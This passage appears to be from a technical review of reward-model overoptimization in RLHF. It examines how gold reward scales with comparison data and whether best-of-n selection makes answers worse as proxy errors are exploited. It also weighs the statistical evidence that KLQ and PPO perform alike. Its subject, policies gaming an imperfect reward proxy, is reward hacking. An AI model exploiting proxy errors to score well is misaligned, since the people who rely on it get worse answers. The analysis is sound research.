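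The test used 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. Aouad and colleagues optimized each proxy by best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, and by reweighting the same responses with a range of λ values. They recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached. They did not train a policy, so drift and unfinished runs could not affect the results.

The peaks rose almost linearly with √(log M). For the smallest proxy with best-of-n and noiseless labels, a linear fit to √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The results were similar for the larger proxies, for reweighting, and for noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones.

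The fits rule out fast growth much more clearly than they identify the square root. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation, which was not significantly different from the square-root fit. Over the experiment's range, a straight line in log M never departs from √(log M) by more than about 4% of the total rise. With noisy labels and the smallest proxy, log M fitted slightly better. The square root fitted significantly better for the larger proxies with noiseless labels.

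Proxies trained on more comparisons also saw more prompts and took more training steps. Each step used 600 comparisons from two prompts, and each proxy made one pass through its data, so the smallest dataset allowed one step on two prompts and the largest allowed 500 steps on 1,000 prompts. Part of the early growth may come from proxies that had barely begun to learn. The ten points in each fit also appear to be checkpoints of one training run, so the close fit gives little information about how much another seed would change the curve.

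The theory does not describe this experiment literally, either. In the theory, a policy gains nothing from responses that appear in no comparison. In the experiment, none of the test prompts appeared in the training data, so the proxies must have generalized from other prompts. Aouad and colleagues let p stand for this generalization but did not measure it.

### Flattening or decline

The theory of Aouad and colleagues predicts that gold reward stops rising, but doesn't fall, once K passes the limit set by the data. The proxy in their proof assigns each response its expected gold reward given the comparisons. A policy's expected gold reward therefore equals its expected proxy reward, so a larger KL budget can't reduce it.

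The fits don't show whether the experimental curves flattened or declined, because they use only the highest gold reward for each proxy, and a curve that levels off can have the same maximum as one that falls afterwards. Khalaf and colleagues classify steady improvement and a rise followed by a fall as separate cases. The two call for different precautions, since a very large n wastes computation if the curve levels off but makes the answers worse if it falls.

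The declines that Gao and colleagues saw in 2022 do not contradict the theorem, because their proxies did not score each response by its expected gold reward. A network trained on comparisons gives each response a single best-fitting score and does not automatically correct it when there is little evidence.

For example, suppose 99% of responses are ordinary. Their gold rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy scores them correctly. The other 1% are odd responses with a gold reward of −1, and their proxy scores are −1 plus random error with a standard deviation of 4. Best-of-10 usually picks an ordinary response and raises gold reward to about 1.5. Best-of-10,000 almost always picks an odd response with a large error, so gold reward falls to about −1. If the proxy gave every odd response its expected reward of −1, best-of-10,000 would pick an ordinary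 response and raise gold reward to about 3.85.

The proxies in Aouad and colleagues' experiment were also networks trained on comparisons, so the theorem doesn't rule out a decline for them. Two differences from 2022 would make declines milder: the smallest proxy had 600 million parameters instead of 3 million, and n stopped at 8,192 instead of 60,000.

The theorem also doesn't support Aouad and colleagues' advice to let K grow only in proportion to log(pM), because exceeding that budget does no harm in their model. The advice may still be sound for real proxies. Testing it would require measuring the KL at which each gold curve peaks, but the fits only concern peak height.

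### A null result and the noise between runs

A frontier from reweighting has no training noise, but the methods compared with it do. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* shows how large that noise can be. Its method, KLQ, trains a network to predict the reward, minus future KL penalties, that will follow each choice of token. It writes the prediction as

τ log(π/π₀) + V,

where τ is the penalty coefficient and V is the value of the text so far. Improving the prediction therefore changes the policy directly. The paper proves that idealized KLQ updates match those of a modified PPO.

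The experiments used 1-billion-parameter Pythia policies on Reddit summaries and on helpful, harmless dialogue. The paper plots reward against KL at the end of KLQ and PPO runs trained with a range of penalties. The two methods' curves were very similar, and the paper attributes most of the differences to noise. On a true frontier, reward would rise steadily with KL, but it did not for either method.

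This null result doesn't prove that the methods are equal. Suppose final reward varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, and one method is truly better by 0.1. If researchers train each method once, the worse one scores higher about 24% of the time. They need eight runs of each method for the true gap to be twice the standard error of the measured gap. Scoring more prompts measures each trained policy more precisely but doesn't show what another seed would have produced.

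The sweep by Monteiro Paes and colleagues shows similar variation. Two GRPO runs on safety with the same listed settings reached gains of 2.104 and 1.909. That difference is about six times the 0.033 gap between the best GRPO run and the best PPO run, so the best runs don't show which algorithm is better on this task. The seed may not be the only cause of the difference. The last four GRPO runs in the list reached gains between 1.886 and 1.909, while the other nine all exceeded 2.03, which suggests that some unlisted setting changed.

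The KLQ paper smooths its curves with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each point with a weighted average of its neighbors. Smoothing hides the scatter that would show how noisy the results are, and it can shift the curve. For example, three exact points on the frontier √(2KL), at 0, 2 and 4 nats, have rewards of 0, 2 and 2.83, so an equal-weight average lowers the middle point from 2 to 1.61. The curve drops more when a method's points are widely spaced. Plotting individual runs, with several seeds at each penalty, would be more informative than a smooth line.

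Keeping only the best points has the opposite effect, as with the upper edge of the DPO plots. Runs are more likely to land on that edge if their KL was underestimated or their reward was high by chance. Measuring the selected policies again on new prompts removes the effect of chance in measurement. Removing the effect of chance in training as well requires retraining with the selected settings and new seeds.

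The choice of evaluator also affects the comparison. GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's responses to PPO's at every penalty on both datasets, although the reward–KL curves hardly differed. The test used 32 prompts per dataset, with each pair of responses judged in both orders. A win rate from 32 prompts has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, and judging each pair twice doesn't add independent prompts. The consistency across separately trained policies is encouraging, but the same prompts were used at every penalty. The comparisons also matched policies by penalty coefficient rather than by KL.

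A frontier computed by reweighting would make the null result more informative by showing whether KLQ and PPO, which performed similarly, are both close to the best possible tradeoff between reward and KL divergence or both far below it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used the same public reward model for summaries as the KLQ paper, with similar Pythia policies.

### Which of the 2026 claims survive

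The Jeffreys formula is exact and contains the square-root law as a special case. Best-of-n is close to the best possible trade-off between proxy reward and KL in both tasks, though the evidence weakens beyond about 5 nats. The PPO and GRPO runs fell well short of it. It is not yet known whether better settings or longer training would close the gap.

The gain in gold reward from more comparisons grows far more slowly than the square root of their number. The exact form of this growth is less certain, as is the advice about how large a KL budget the data can support. The KLQ experiments don't establish that KLQ and PPO differ in reward per nat, and the judge's preference needs testing on more prompts and at equal KL.
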